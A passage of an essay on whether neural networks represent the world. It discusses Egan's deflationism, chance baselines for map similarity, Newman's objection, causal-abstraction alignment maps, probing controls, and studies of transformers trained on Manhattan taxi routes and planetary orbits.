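Other researchers measure one condition at a time. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) used a coefficient to measure how closely a model follows Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Across five families of models, larger and more capable ones followed it more closely. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence and recommends using the formal theory as a standard for measuring departures. These results show that approximate coherence is worth studying, but inferring from them that a more coherent model has *more of a belief* would repeat the mistake about the beans.

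### Letting the explanation decide

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan gives up the search for a boundary in a different way. She argues that the representational vehicles in cognitive science are real causes of behaviour, but their content belongs to a "gloss", an informal description theorists add for their own purposes.

Egan's main example is the state in a frog's brain that makes its tongue shoot out. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things all cause this state, and Egan doubts that any natural fact makes one of them its content. A theorist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment may choose "fly", while one who wants to explain how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Once a theorist chooses "fly", the state misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating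 Mental Representation*, Egan says that content lets theorists sort a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, and that accuracy conditions exist only relative to a gloss.

Egan requires a fit between the mechanism and the world, so theorists can't choose whatever content they like. They could justify describing a system's states as representing share prices only if the states tracked the market, which would almost certainly require a causal connection.

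Someone explaining why travellers keep missing D could describe the five-town network's states as a mistaken map of the road. Someone explaining how the network subtracts one coordinate from another could leave the road out, and neither would be wrong. This is close to a threshold that shifts with the purpose of the explanation, although the purpose helps determine what the states represent as well as how good a match they need. Representation here isn't graded, because the states don't represent the road to some intermediate extent.

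Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that being unable to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on anyone's interests. Some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works and the environment it works in. The same reasoning applies to poor matches, where failing to find the boundary between a wrong map and no map is weak evidence that there isn't one.

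Mace and Roskies raise a different objection, that neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles without first assigning them content. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that researchers must find out which stimuli or behaviours the neural activity is related to, but that these relations are objective and belong to the theory. She says only the choice of content that goes beyond them is pragmatic. If so, Egan and her realist critics can agree on nearly everything a researcher would measure in the five-town network, but they disagree about whether those measurements could ever settle what the states represent.

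### What a single scale would lose

Some critics think such views eliminate the question. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of representations is just convenient labelling, theorists lose their main reason for positing them. And if calling the states a map makes no difference, asking whether they are a wrong map or no map seems pointless.

In reply to a related complaint, Egan says that successful explanations often seem to make their subject disappear, as when biochemistry explained life without a vital force. One could add that biochemistry didn't abolish the difference between a living cell and a dead one. Similarly, a researcher who stops asking whether a network *really* has a map can still ask how well its states match the road and how far the network's answers depend on the arrangement of those states, and both questions have answers whatever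 we call the states.

The objection is fair when graded status merges these answers into one number. For example, a researcher might multiply a map's similarity to the road by the share of the network's answers that depend on the map, and call the product the degree to which the network represents the road.

| Network | Similarity | Share of answers that depend on the arrangement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
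| D and E swapped, map always used | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Perfect map, sometimes used | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Scrambled arrangement, always used | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect arrangement, never used | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks with a product of 0.7 need different repairs. Exchanging the states for D and E would correct every mistake made by the network in the first row. The network in the second row has a correct map, so any mistakes come from the 30 per cent of answers that it produces some other way, and rearranging its states would make it worse. During training, a rise in the product could mean that the map was improving or that the network was using it more.

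Two networks can both score zero for structural similarity when one uses a scrambled arrangement of states and the other ignores its arrangement. On the view that similarity must explain success, the first network has a terrible map and the second has no map. Moving the states into the right arrangement would correct the first network's mistakes and change nothing in the second, but a researcher could not tell this from the scores alone.

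## When a match is no better than chance

If someone shuffles the five towns on the road at random, one or two neighbouring pairs usually stay together by luck. So even internal states that have nothing to do with the road will rarely score zero for shared neighbours. The *chance level* is the score expected from pairing items at random, or from a network that has learned nothing. Anyone who holds that representation requires some similarity needs to know this level, because without it they can't tell whether a score of 0.6 is far better than chance or no better.

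### Counting the orders

Five towns can occupy the five positions on the internal map in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Only two of these orders, A-B-C-D-E and its reverse, keep all four neighbouring pairs.

To find the orders that keep exactly three pairs, we can cut the road in one place and rejoin the two pieces differently. Cutting between A and B leaves the pieces A and B–C–D–E. Either piece can come first and the longer one can run in either direction, which gives four orders. Two of them restore the original road, forwards or backwards, so two are new. If we cut between B and C, both pieces can be reversed, which gives eight orders, six of them new. The other two cuts are mirror images of these, so the total is 2 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 16.

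| Neighbouring pairs kept | Number of orders | Share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12% |
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 48 | 40% |
| 3 | 16 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% |

The map with D and E swapped keeps three of the four neighbouring pairs. Of the 120 possible orders, 18 (15 per cent) keep at least three. A random order keeps 1.6 pairs on average, because each of the four pairs has a 4 in 10 chance of landing in neighbouring positions. The average score for a random order in Tversky's formula with equal weights is about 0.28.

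The correlation between distances is more convenient to compare with chance, because it averages exactly 0 over all 120 orders. Ten of those orders, or 8 per cent, score at least 0.7, the swapped map's correlation. They are the correct order, the four orders that swap one pair of adjacent towns, and the reverses of these five.

The two measures can give different results when used to judge whether a map is better than chance. The order A, C, B, E, D keeps two neighbouring pairs, which is typical of a scramble, since 55 per cent of random orders keep at least as many. But its distances have a correlation of 0.4 with those on the road, which is fairly unusual, since 13 per cent of random orders reach that level.

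An investigator who tries several comparisons and reports the best one also has to allow for the extra attempts. Suppose a network has ten layers, and each layer independently puts the towns in a random order. The probability that at least one layer reaches a correlation of 0.7 is 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or about 58 per cent.

### Newman's objection

These counts assume that each state belongs to a particular town before anyone calculates a score. Suppose instead that the investigator chooses the pairing after looking at the states. The states lie one unit apart along a line, so the investigator can pair the first with A, the second with B and so on, which makes all ten distances correct. This works for all 120 orders, so the investigator cannot use a perfect score to tell which order the network had.

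This still requires the states to be evenly spaced, unless the investigator can choose the relation as well as the pairing. Spacing then doesn't matter, because any list of pairs counts as a relation. A mug, a pen, a key, a coin and a stamp, for example, form ten pairs. Each pair can be on a list or off it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. Sixty of these link the five objects in a single chain, just as being neighbours links the towns. Any five things therefore have sixty relations with exactly the structure of the road.

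The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic nature. Newman argued that if we say only that some relation among the things in the world has a certain structure, we say nothing about them except how many there are. Williams cites Newman as an early source of a worry that has since come up in several debates. He says that an account of representation based only on structural correspondence would count any structure as a representation and leave what each one represented radically indeterminate.

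Newman's objection defeats an account that requires only that *some* pairing and *some* relation produce a match. It has much less force when an investigator specifies both in advance, for instance by pairing each town with the state its name produces and comparing distances in activation space. Only two of the 120 orders then match perfectly. Defenders of exploited similarity also require the system to use the relation, which excludes arbitrary lists.

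### How far the map may be adjusted

Most comparisons fall between a fixed score and Newman's free choice. The investigator keeps the pairing but adjusts the internal map before measuring the match, and the permitted adjustments affect what counts as a good score.

In **Procrustes analysis**, the investigator shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other. The score is the squared error that remains. The five towns, A to E, are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 when measured from the middle of the road. Their states in the swapped map are at −2, −1, 0, 2 and 1. Multiplying each town's position by its state's position and adding the results gives 4 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 9, while a perfect match would give 10. The remaining error, as a share of the total, is 1 − (9/10)² = 0.19.

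**The Gromov–Hausdorff distance** considers every possible pairing between two sets of points. An item may have more than one partner but must have at least one. For each pairing, we find the largest difference between a distance in one set and the corresponding distance in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half of the smallest such value:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = ½ × min over pairings of max |*d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*y*, *y*′)|

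Here *x* is paired with *y*, and *x*′ with *y*′. If the swapped map's states are paired with the towns in order along the line, every difference is zero, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the map and the road is also zero. This distance depends only on shape, not on names, so swapping D and E doesn't change it.

It is still stricter than Newman's free choice, because it fixes the relation in advance. Suppose five states are all 2.5 units from one another. Any one-to-one pairing makes the distances between neighbouring towns wrong by 1.5 units, and pairings that are not one-to-one give larger errors, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is 0.75.

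A linear map can also stretch some directions and ignore others. Suppose a network has five units, each active for only one town. The five states are then equally far apart, so their arrangement reflects nothing about the road. But a linear map can still give every town its correct position by multiplying the five units' activities by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and adding the results. Other multipliers would produce any other positions just as easily.

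**An unrestricted function** needs only a different state for each town, because it can work like a lookup table.

The next table compares the swapped map with the five equally distant states. Each entry is the remaining squared error, where 0 is a perfect match.

| What the investigator may adjust | D and E swapped | Equally distant states |
|---|---|---|
| Position, rotation, reflection and scale | 0.19 | 0.75 |
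| All of these, and the pairing | 0 | 0.75 |
| Any linear map, with a fixed pairing | 0.19 | 0 |
| Any function, with a fixed pairing | 0 | 0 |

If we allow any linear map, the states with no trace of the road score better than a map with one mistake. This can easily happen in practice, because a layer of a language model usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and five states in a space that large rarely lie on a single line. Investigators usually guard against this by fitting the linear map on some towns and testing it on others. If the investigator left E out when fitting the five-unit network, nothing would determine the multiplier for E's unit, so the prediction for E would be a guess.

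Researchers disagree about whether linear maps are the right limit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites neuroscientists who consider them too permissive and others who consider them perhaps too restrictive. It also describes small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, but it identifies no established case in a pretrained large language model where a non-linear representation plays a causal role. Li and colleagues explain that if the function that reads off the map is extremely complex, its success shows only that the input contained the information and the network didn't destroy it.

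### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Here the target is the algorithm and the relations to match are causal, so changing a step in the algorithm should affect its answer in the same way as changing the corresponding part of the network affects the network's answer.

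To test this, researchers run the network on two inputs. They use a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to convert the network's states into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent a step in the algorithm. They copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into an ordinary state and let the network finish. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network's output then matches the algorithm's output after the same exchange.

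Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different states.
3. At every layer, some state would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
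5. The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

The proof relies on different inputs putting the network in different states. The alignment map can treat these states as entries in a table, put the value of the algorithm's step in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the others. After an exchange, it can convert the coordinates into whatever state produces the required answer. The alignment map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

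Experiments on a logic task show how much information the score can lose. The network receives three pairs of items and checks whether the items in each pair are equal. If P, Q and R stand for the three results, one algorithm computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", while another computes "Q and (P or R)". The two always give the same answer but reach it by different steps. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one algorithm or the other, so they knew which was correct for each network. In the layer they had trained to carry out the steps, linear alignment maps gave the correct algorithm a near-perfect score and the incorrect one about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, the correct and incorrect algorithms scored almost the same.

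A perfect alignment map may exist but be hard to find. On a related task, the researchers tested an algorithm whose only intermediate step was to copy part of the input. Even non-linear maps scored around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When the researchers reduced the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, a non-linear map scored over 99 per cent on those 1,000. The map had enough capacity to memorise a small set of examples but not to fit a large one.

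Restricting the alignment map to linear functions prevents the general result, but not every spurious match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports misleading linear maps in two language models. The team looked in Pythia-1b for a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. One direction in the model's activation space separates subjects by gender, and another influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear alignment map linked the two directions and so made the subject's gender control the verb.

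The second case looks more plausible because it involves a rule people use. In two-digit addition, the sum of the ones digits determines whether to carry a one. The researchers found a linear map that seemed to locate this step in Llama 3.1 8B, since exchanging the coordinate changed the tens digit as it should. But when they removed the two dimensions the map relied on, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

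Alignment maps restricted to rotations did worse on both tasks, which supports using stricter mappings. But the 2026 paper also proves that rotations can produce spurious matches under stronger conditions.

In an earlier dispute over a similar problem, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can create an illusion of causal structure by using directions that have no effect on the rest of the network. Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't necessarily a fault, because a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions. Sutter and colleagues answer in their 2026 paper that the fault lies in connecting two causally unrelated directions, whether or not either one affects the rest of the network.

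### Measuring the chance level

When a mapping is too complicated for us to count the possible matches, researchers can measure the chance level instead. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to do this for probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. In a control task, each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and the probe has to learn these labels. The network can't have learned labels invented after its training, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If the probe does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its real score is weak evidence about how the network organises its information.

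The five units that each respond to one town would fail this test. A linear probe could fit the correct positions perfectly, but it could fit every other order perfectly too, so the real and control scores would be equal.

The researcher must train a new probe for each set of random labels. Otherwise the comparison is unfair, because a probe that has memorised the correct positions will do badly when scored against different ones.

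Control tasks did not settle how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues report that other researchers proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, or favouring probes with a short description, but that the debate remained unresolved. Arora and colleagues have since applied control tasks to causal abstraction.

Comparing against random labels also can't show whether a network learned its structure or inherited it from the input. Suppose the input for each town is its distance from A, and each unit in the first layer multiplies this number by a random weight. The states then lie along a line in the right order and with the right spacing, so their distances have a correlation of 1 with those on the road. Only two of the 120 orders give a correlation this high, yet the network has learned nothing. Comparing it with an untrained network reveals this,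 because the untrained network also scores 1.

Text can contain inherited structure in a less obvious form. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world, including some geography. Linear projections of these counts come very close to GloVe, a well-known set of learned word vectors. If a network received the counts as input, it might not have learned the map of the world found in its internal states.

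Sutter and colleagues' recent experiments include measurements of untrained networks on two tasks. In the first, a small network decides whether the vectors are equal within both of two pairs or within neither. In the second, Pythia language models are given a text in which one person gives something to another, and have to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. The table gives results for non-linear alignment maps, and its language-model results are for the 410-million-parameter version.

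| Task | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs of vectors | Over 80% | Near-perfect |
| Naming the recipient, with names used to fit the alignment map | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Naming the recipient, with new names | No successful alignment | Perfect |

The second row gives no evidence that training mattered. The researchers also found near-perfect matches in untrained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which are too small to learn the task even with full training. The trained and untrained models do score differently in the last row, which suggests that the alignment map for random weights had relied on memorised names. Linear maps also distinguished the two models on familiar names, because the maps' scores followed the model's own performance as training progressed. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes linear maps intuitively attractive,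 but they can't give a formal reason for preferring them.

A trained network may have a map even if an untrained one also scores high. Training might leave the first layer unchanged while later layers learn to use the distances it already provides. The network would then have a map that training didn't create.

### Chance as a minimum for representation

The chance level may seem to be the minimum degree of match that the threshold view requires. A state would then have to match a target better than random states do in order to represent it, even wrongly.

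Whether a map does better than chance depends partly on how many items it has. With three towns, two of the six possible orders are perfect, so a perfect map would arise by luck one time in three. With ten towns, the probability is 1 in 1,814,400. A network could rely on a perfect map of three towns even though no shuffling test on those towns could show that the match was more than luck. The small number of towns limits the investigator's evidence but doesn't affect whether the network has a map.

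On the view that similarity must explain success, a wrong map can also match its target no better than chance, because random states count as a terrible map if the network still uses the distances between them. A misrepresentation can even match its target worse than chance. For example, a photographic negative shows the brightest parts of a scene as the darkest, so its shades match the scene's brightness worse than randomly chosen shades would. This mismatch is too regular to be an accident, so the negative is clearly related to the scene.

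A score well above chance is better treated as evidence that the match needs an explanation. Williams mentions two alternatives to representation. The match may be a coincidence, or the states may match the target only because both match something else. Shuffling the labels can show that coincidence is unlikely, but it can't rule out the second alternative. If the five states represent the bus route, for example, their correlation with the road is still 0.7 because the route resembles the road. Only 8 per cent of random orders reach that correlation.

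## Which domain and which relations the map is compared with

The road and the bus route are two domains that partly fit the same set of states. A single domain can also offer several relations to compare with the map. On the five-town road, a traveller can go only right from A, only left from E, and either way from B, C or D. Suppose a network gives B, C and D one shared state, and that this state and the states for A and E are all one unit apart. The states are then a poor map of distance, because the distances between the towns' states have a correlation of only 0.44 with distances along the road. But they are a perfect map of legal moves, because two towns have different states exactly when they allow different moves.

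Researchers have met the same problem in networks trained on taxi routes and on the orbits of planets.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. They took pick-up and drop-off points from the city's taxi records and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, listed the turns between them as compass directions, and ended with a stop symbol. The networks never received a map and only had to predict the next direction.

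The researchers built three sets of routes. One had 2.9 million shortest paths. Another had 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they varied street lengths to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks.

The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all their top-ranked turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

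They therefore tested longer sequences of moves. On the five-town road, "left" is legal from both B and C, but "left, left" is legal only from C. A network that tracks its position should accept "left, left" after any route that ends at C and reject it after any route that ends at B. This gives two tests:

- *Compression* uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
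- *Distinction* uses two routes that end at different intersections or have different destinations. Precision is the share of the differences the network makes between them that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it makes.

A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 0.01.

| Training routes | Top-ranked turn is legal | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
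|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different places, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. The compression test, which measures the second ability, is strict because a pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one continuation after one route but not after the other. A small change in probability near the 0.01 threshold can cause a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids such sensitive thresholds.

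### The reconstructed map and the detours

To see what map the random-walk network's routes implied, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to draw the streets these routes would need. The algorithm kept the true intersections and used true streets wherever possible. The resulting map looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that went east, and others would have needed flyovers.

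To test whether the network had the right map but made occasional errors, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the city's street map.

They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. When 1 per cent of turns were replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When 10 per cent were replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still gave valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74 per cent when three quarters were.

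### Looking inside the random-walk network

These results are from 2024 and rely mostly on the networks' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the same random-walk network and concluded that it had a highly faithful map.

The researchers first looked for a pattern of activity for each intersection. From these patterns they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. To test whether the network used the patterns, in 200 cases they replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of cases the network chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers inserted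 patterns for random intersections.

To test for streets, they inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move and measured which other pattern grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to the network confusing one intersection with another. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so when the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's position. This happens mostly on long, unfamiliar trips. In the trips used to draw the map, the origin and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, whereas the training routes started nine moves from their destination.

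Their account also changes what the compression score means. They examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network's states gave the correct shared intersection for every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, though the states still gave the right position almost every time. The test was sensitive to how difficult the rest of the trip was. The comparison with randomly changed turns doesn't rule out this explanation, because a network that loses track of its position doesn't make scattered errors.

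Strengthening the signal for the true position improved compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, but it didn't remove the failures.

The two networks trained on shortest paths are a different matter. The table compares one of them with the random-walk network.

| What Beckmann and colleagues measured | Random walks | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections they could read with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 12.7% |
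| Next intersections they could predict from the current state and a move | 89.2% | 23.5% |
| Intersections whose pattern gave exactly the right legal moves | 99.4% | 18.1% |
| Typical error when they steered the taxi in a chosen direction | 18° | 26° |

The shortest-path network's map of the streets is poor, but it represents direction fairly well. Vafa and colleagues had read its position correctly in 91 per cent of cases, but they used a different method and counted moments in a trip rather than intersections.

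Different training can improve these networks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next symbol. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks and found that this training raised the share of next intersections they could predict from 82 to 95 per cent, but raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the shortest-path data when networks learn to predict several turns at once.

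### One wrong map, many local rules or no map

A network with one mistaken map should make the same mistake at an intersection regardless of how the taxi got there. If the map has a false street east from a corner, the network should treat east as legal on every route through that corner. A network could instead have many local rules that are each roughly right, such as one for trips up Broadway and another for trips across town, and two of these rules might disagree about the same corner. A network with no map might choose turns from the direction of the destination and patterns in the training routes, without any internal state that represents the corner.

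Local rules can form a single map, as the pages of an atlas do, if they agree where they meet. For example, one rule might put C two units from A, and another might put E two units from C. In a single map of a straight road, E must then be four units from A. If the network's output for the distance from A to E is three, its rules don't form a single map of the road, even though each is correct for its own part.

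| Description | Errors at one corner | Effect of changing the state for that corner |
|---|---|---|
| One mistaken map | The same false street on every route | Changes turns on all routes through the corner |
| Many local rules | Different errors on different kinds of route | Changes turns only where the rule for that route uses the state |
| No map | No pattern that a street layout explains | No systematic change |

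The random-walk network fits none of these descriptions well. Its errors depend on the route, as they would with conflicting local rules, but the interventions suggest that it has a mostly accurate map and sometimes fails to use it properly. The shortest-path networks seem more likely to have local rules, or a sense of direction without a street map. Sending the taxi to the same corners by many routes, and then changing the states for those corners, would help to decide.

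The four views use this evidence differently. If a function acquired in training determines the target, the order of learning matters. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through training. Its states indicated the legal moves before they reliably distinguished individual intersections. Early on, the states may have had only the function of marking legal moves. If so, giving similar states to two corners with the same legal moves was not an error at that point. It became an error if training later preserved the states because they tracked exact positions.

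On the threshold view, whether a network represents the streets depends on which score we use. If the minimum is 0.6, the large random-walk network qualifies by the share of next intersections that researchers could predict (89 per cent), but not by its compression score (0.50).

If similarity must explain success, the replaced positions matter more than either score. However, a detector for each corner could also trigger the correct turn, so that experiment alone doesn't show that the network uses relations between corners. The street experiment is better evidence, because one intersection's pattern and a move together produced the next intersection's pattern, but it concerns only which corners are connected. Beckmann and colleagues could also read latitude and longitude from the patterns, but they didn't show that the network uses this layout to choose turns.

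If representing comes in degrees, the random-walk network represents Manhattan's streets to a greater degree than the shortest-path networks do. The shortest-path networks come closer to the random-walk network on direction, but the scores for direction and streets should be kept separate, for the same reason that a map's accuracy should be kept separate from its use. Beckmann and colleagues similarly recommend asking which capacities a network has instead of whether it has a world model.

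### A test based on learning new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used another method to find out what a network has learned. They adjusted a trained network's weights to fit a small amount of data from a new task, then looked at how it generalised. They call this an *inductive bias probe*, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

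One of their test cases is the same as the five-town road. An agent moves left, moves right or stays put among five positions in a line. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained the network on some sequences of moves, each paired with the label of its final position. They had it label new sequences, then repeated the process with other random labels. If the network sorts sequences by final position, it should give two sequences the same label every time they end in the same place, and often different labels when they don't.

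The trained transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.27 and 0.74. Yet the trained transformer's top-ranked moves were always legal.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks grouped positions by legal moves, as in the arrangement that gives B, C and D one state. In this task and the board game Othello, all five types of network they tested were more likely to confuse positions that allowed the same moves. When they trained a network to draw the Othello board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right legal moves. Such a network has a good map of the legal moves even though its map of the board is poor.

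Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi network. For 91 per cent of intersections, the pattern was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to any other group's average. But the network also distinguished individual intersections, so a map can put intersections with the same moves close together and still represent each one separately. The grouping also makes illegal moves less likely when the network represents the wrong location, because a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is then often legal at the right one.

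### Planets without gravity

In the main experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems and trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planet positions. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Kepler could predict orbits from the fact that planets move in ellipses, while Newton explained them by a force that depends on masses and distance:

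F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

To see which the network was closer to, the researchers trained it on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared its generalisation with that of an "oracle", a model that received these quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

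They then trained it to predict the strength of the force. To find the law behind its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When applied to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had piecemeal rules instead of one universal law.

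The formulas are poor even as local rules. Three of them leave out distance. One makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the predicted force can't double. In reality, halving the distance between two bodies quadruples the force.

The five formulas could also have come from one wrong rule instead of five. If that rule was too complicated for a short formula, the search could have found a different rough approximation of it in each sample. The oracle shows that the search works when the underlying law is simple and the predictions are good. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test each formula on new solar systems from its own sample and from the other four. If the network had five local rules, each formula should do best on its own sample.

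### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the network's design prevented it from learning Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's vectors for these symbols and reached an R² of only 0.86. They think this was too inaccurate to calculate distances, and therefore forces. But these vectors are only the network's input layer, and a network that predicts positions so accurately may recover the missing detail in later layers.

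They then trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the transformers could use. Newton's law needs only two, since together they give the planet's position and approximate velocity.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
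| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions is an excellent map of ellipses and a less accurate map of forces. It also predicts orbits better than the network with two positions. Anyone who tested it only for forces would miss the ellipses, which it represents best.

However, the simulation was simpler than the original. The sun's pull followed the same formula in every system, so force depended only on the planet's position, whereas in the 2025 study masses varied as well. Also, reading a quantity from a network's states doesn't show that the network uses it.

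The other reply is about the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argue that training the network to predict forces damaged what it had already learned. When they left its weights unchanged and fitted only a linear probe, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces in solar systems unlike those used for training. A linear probe fitted to the raw positions reached only 0.45. After they retrained the whole network on forces, the correlation was 0.05.

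The retraining data included stars of only one mass. Internò and colleagues found that the network's states encoded speed and distance from the star less accurately after retraining, while mass remained easy to read from them. Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly and a linear probe could not recover the energy from its states, but retraining raised the correlation to 0.71.

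This is good evidence that the five formulas don't record what the original network contained, but weaker evidence that the network contained Newton's law. The linear probe was still wrong by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula fitted to its predictions had an inverse-square term plus other terms that Newton's law lacks. Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they wanted to know what the network relies on when it learns something new. Information about force that the network loses as soon as it learns a new task may be of little help there.

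### What the orbit network could be wrong about

The three descriptions also apply to the planets. The network could have one false law of force, many rules that each work for some orbits, or no map of forces. In the last case, it could still have a good map of ellipses. The orbit predictions alone can't rule out that possibility, because planets obey both Kepler's and Newton's laws.

The original network's training rewarded accurate positions. If the network achieved them by fitting ellipses, then on the view that function fixes the target, its states never acquired the function of representing force, so they can't misrepresent it. The bad forces it predicts after retraining are mistakes at the new task. On the threshold view, Liu and colleagues' network given 100 past positions would count as a map of ellipses but not of forces if the minimum R² were 0.95, and as a map of both if the minimum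 were 0.85. Someone who thinks representation comes in degrees can say that the network represents both, but ellipses to a greater degree.

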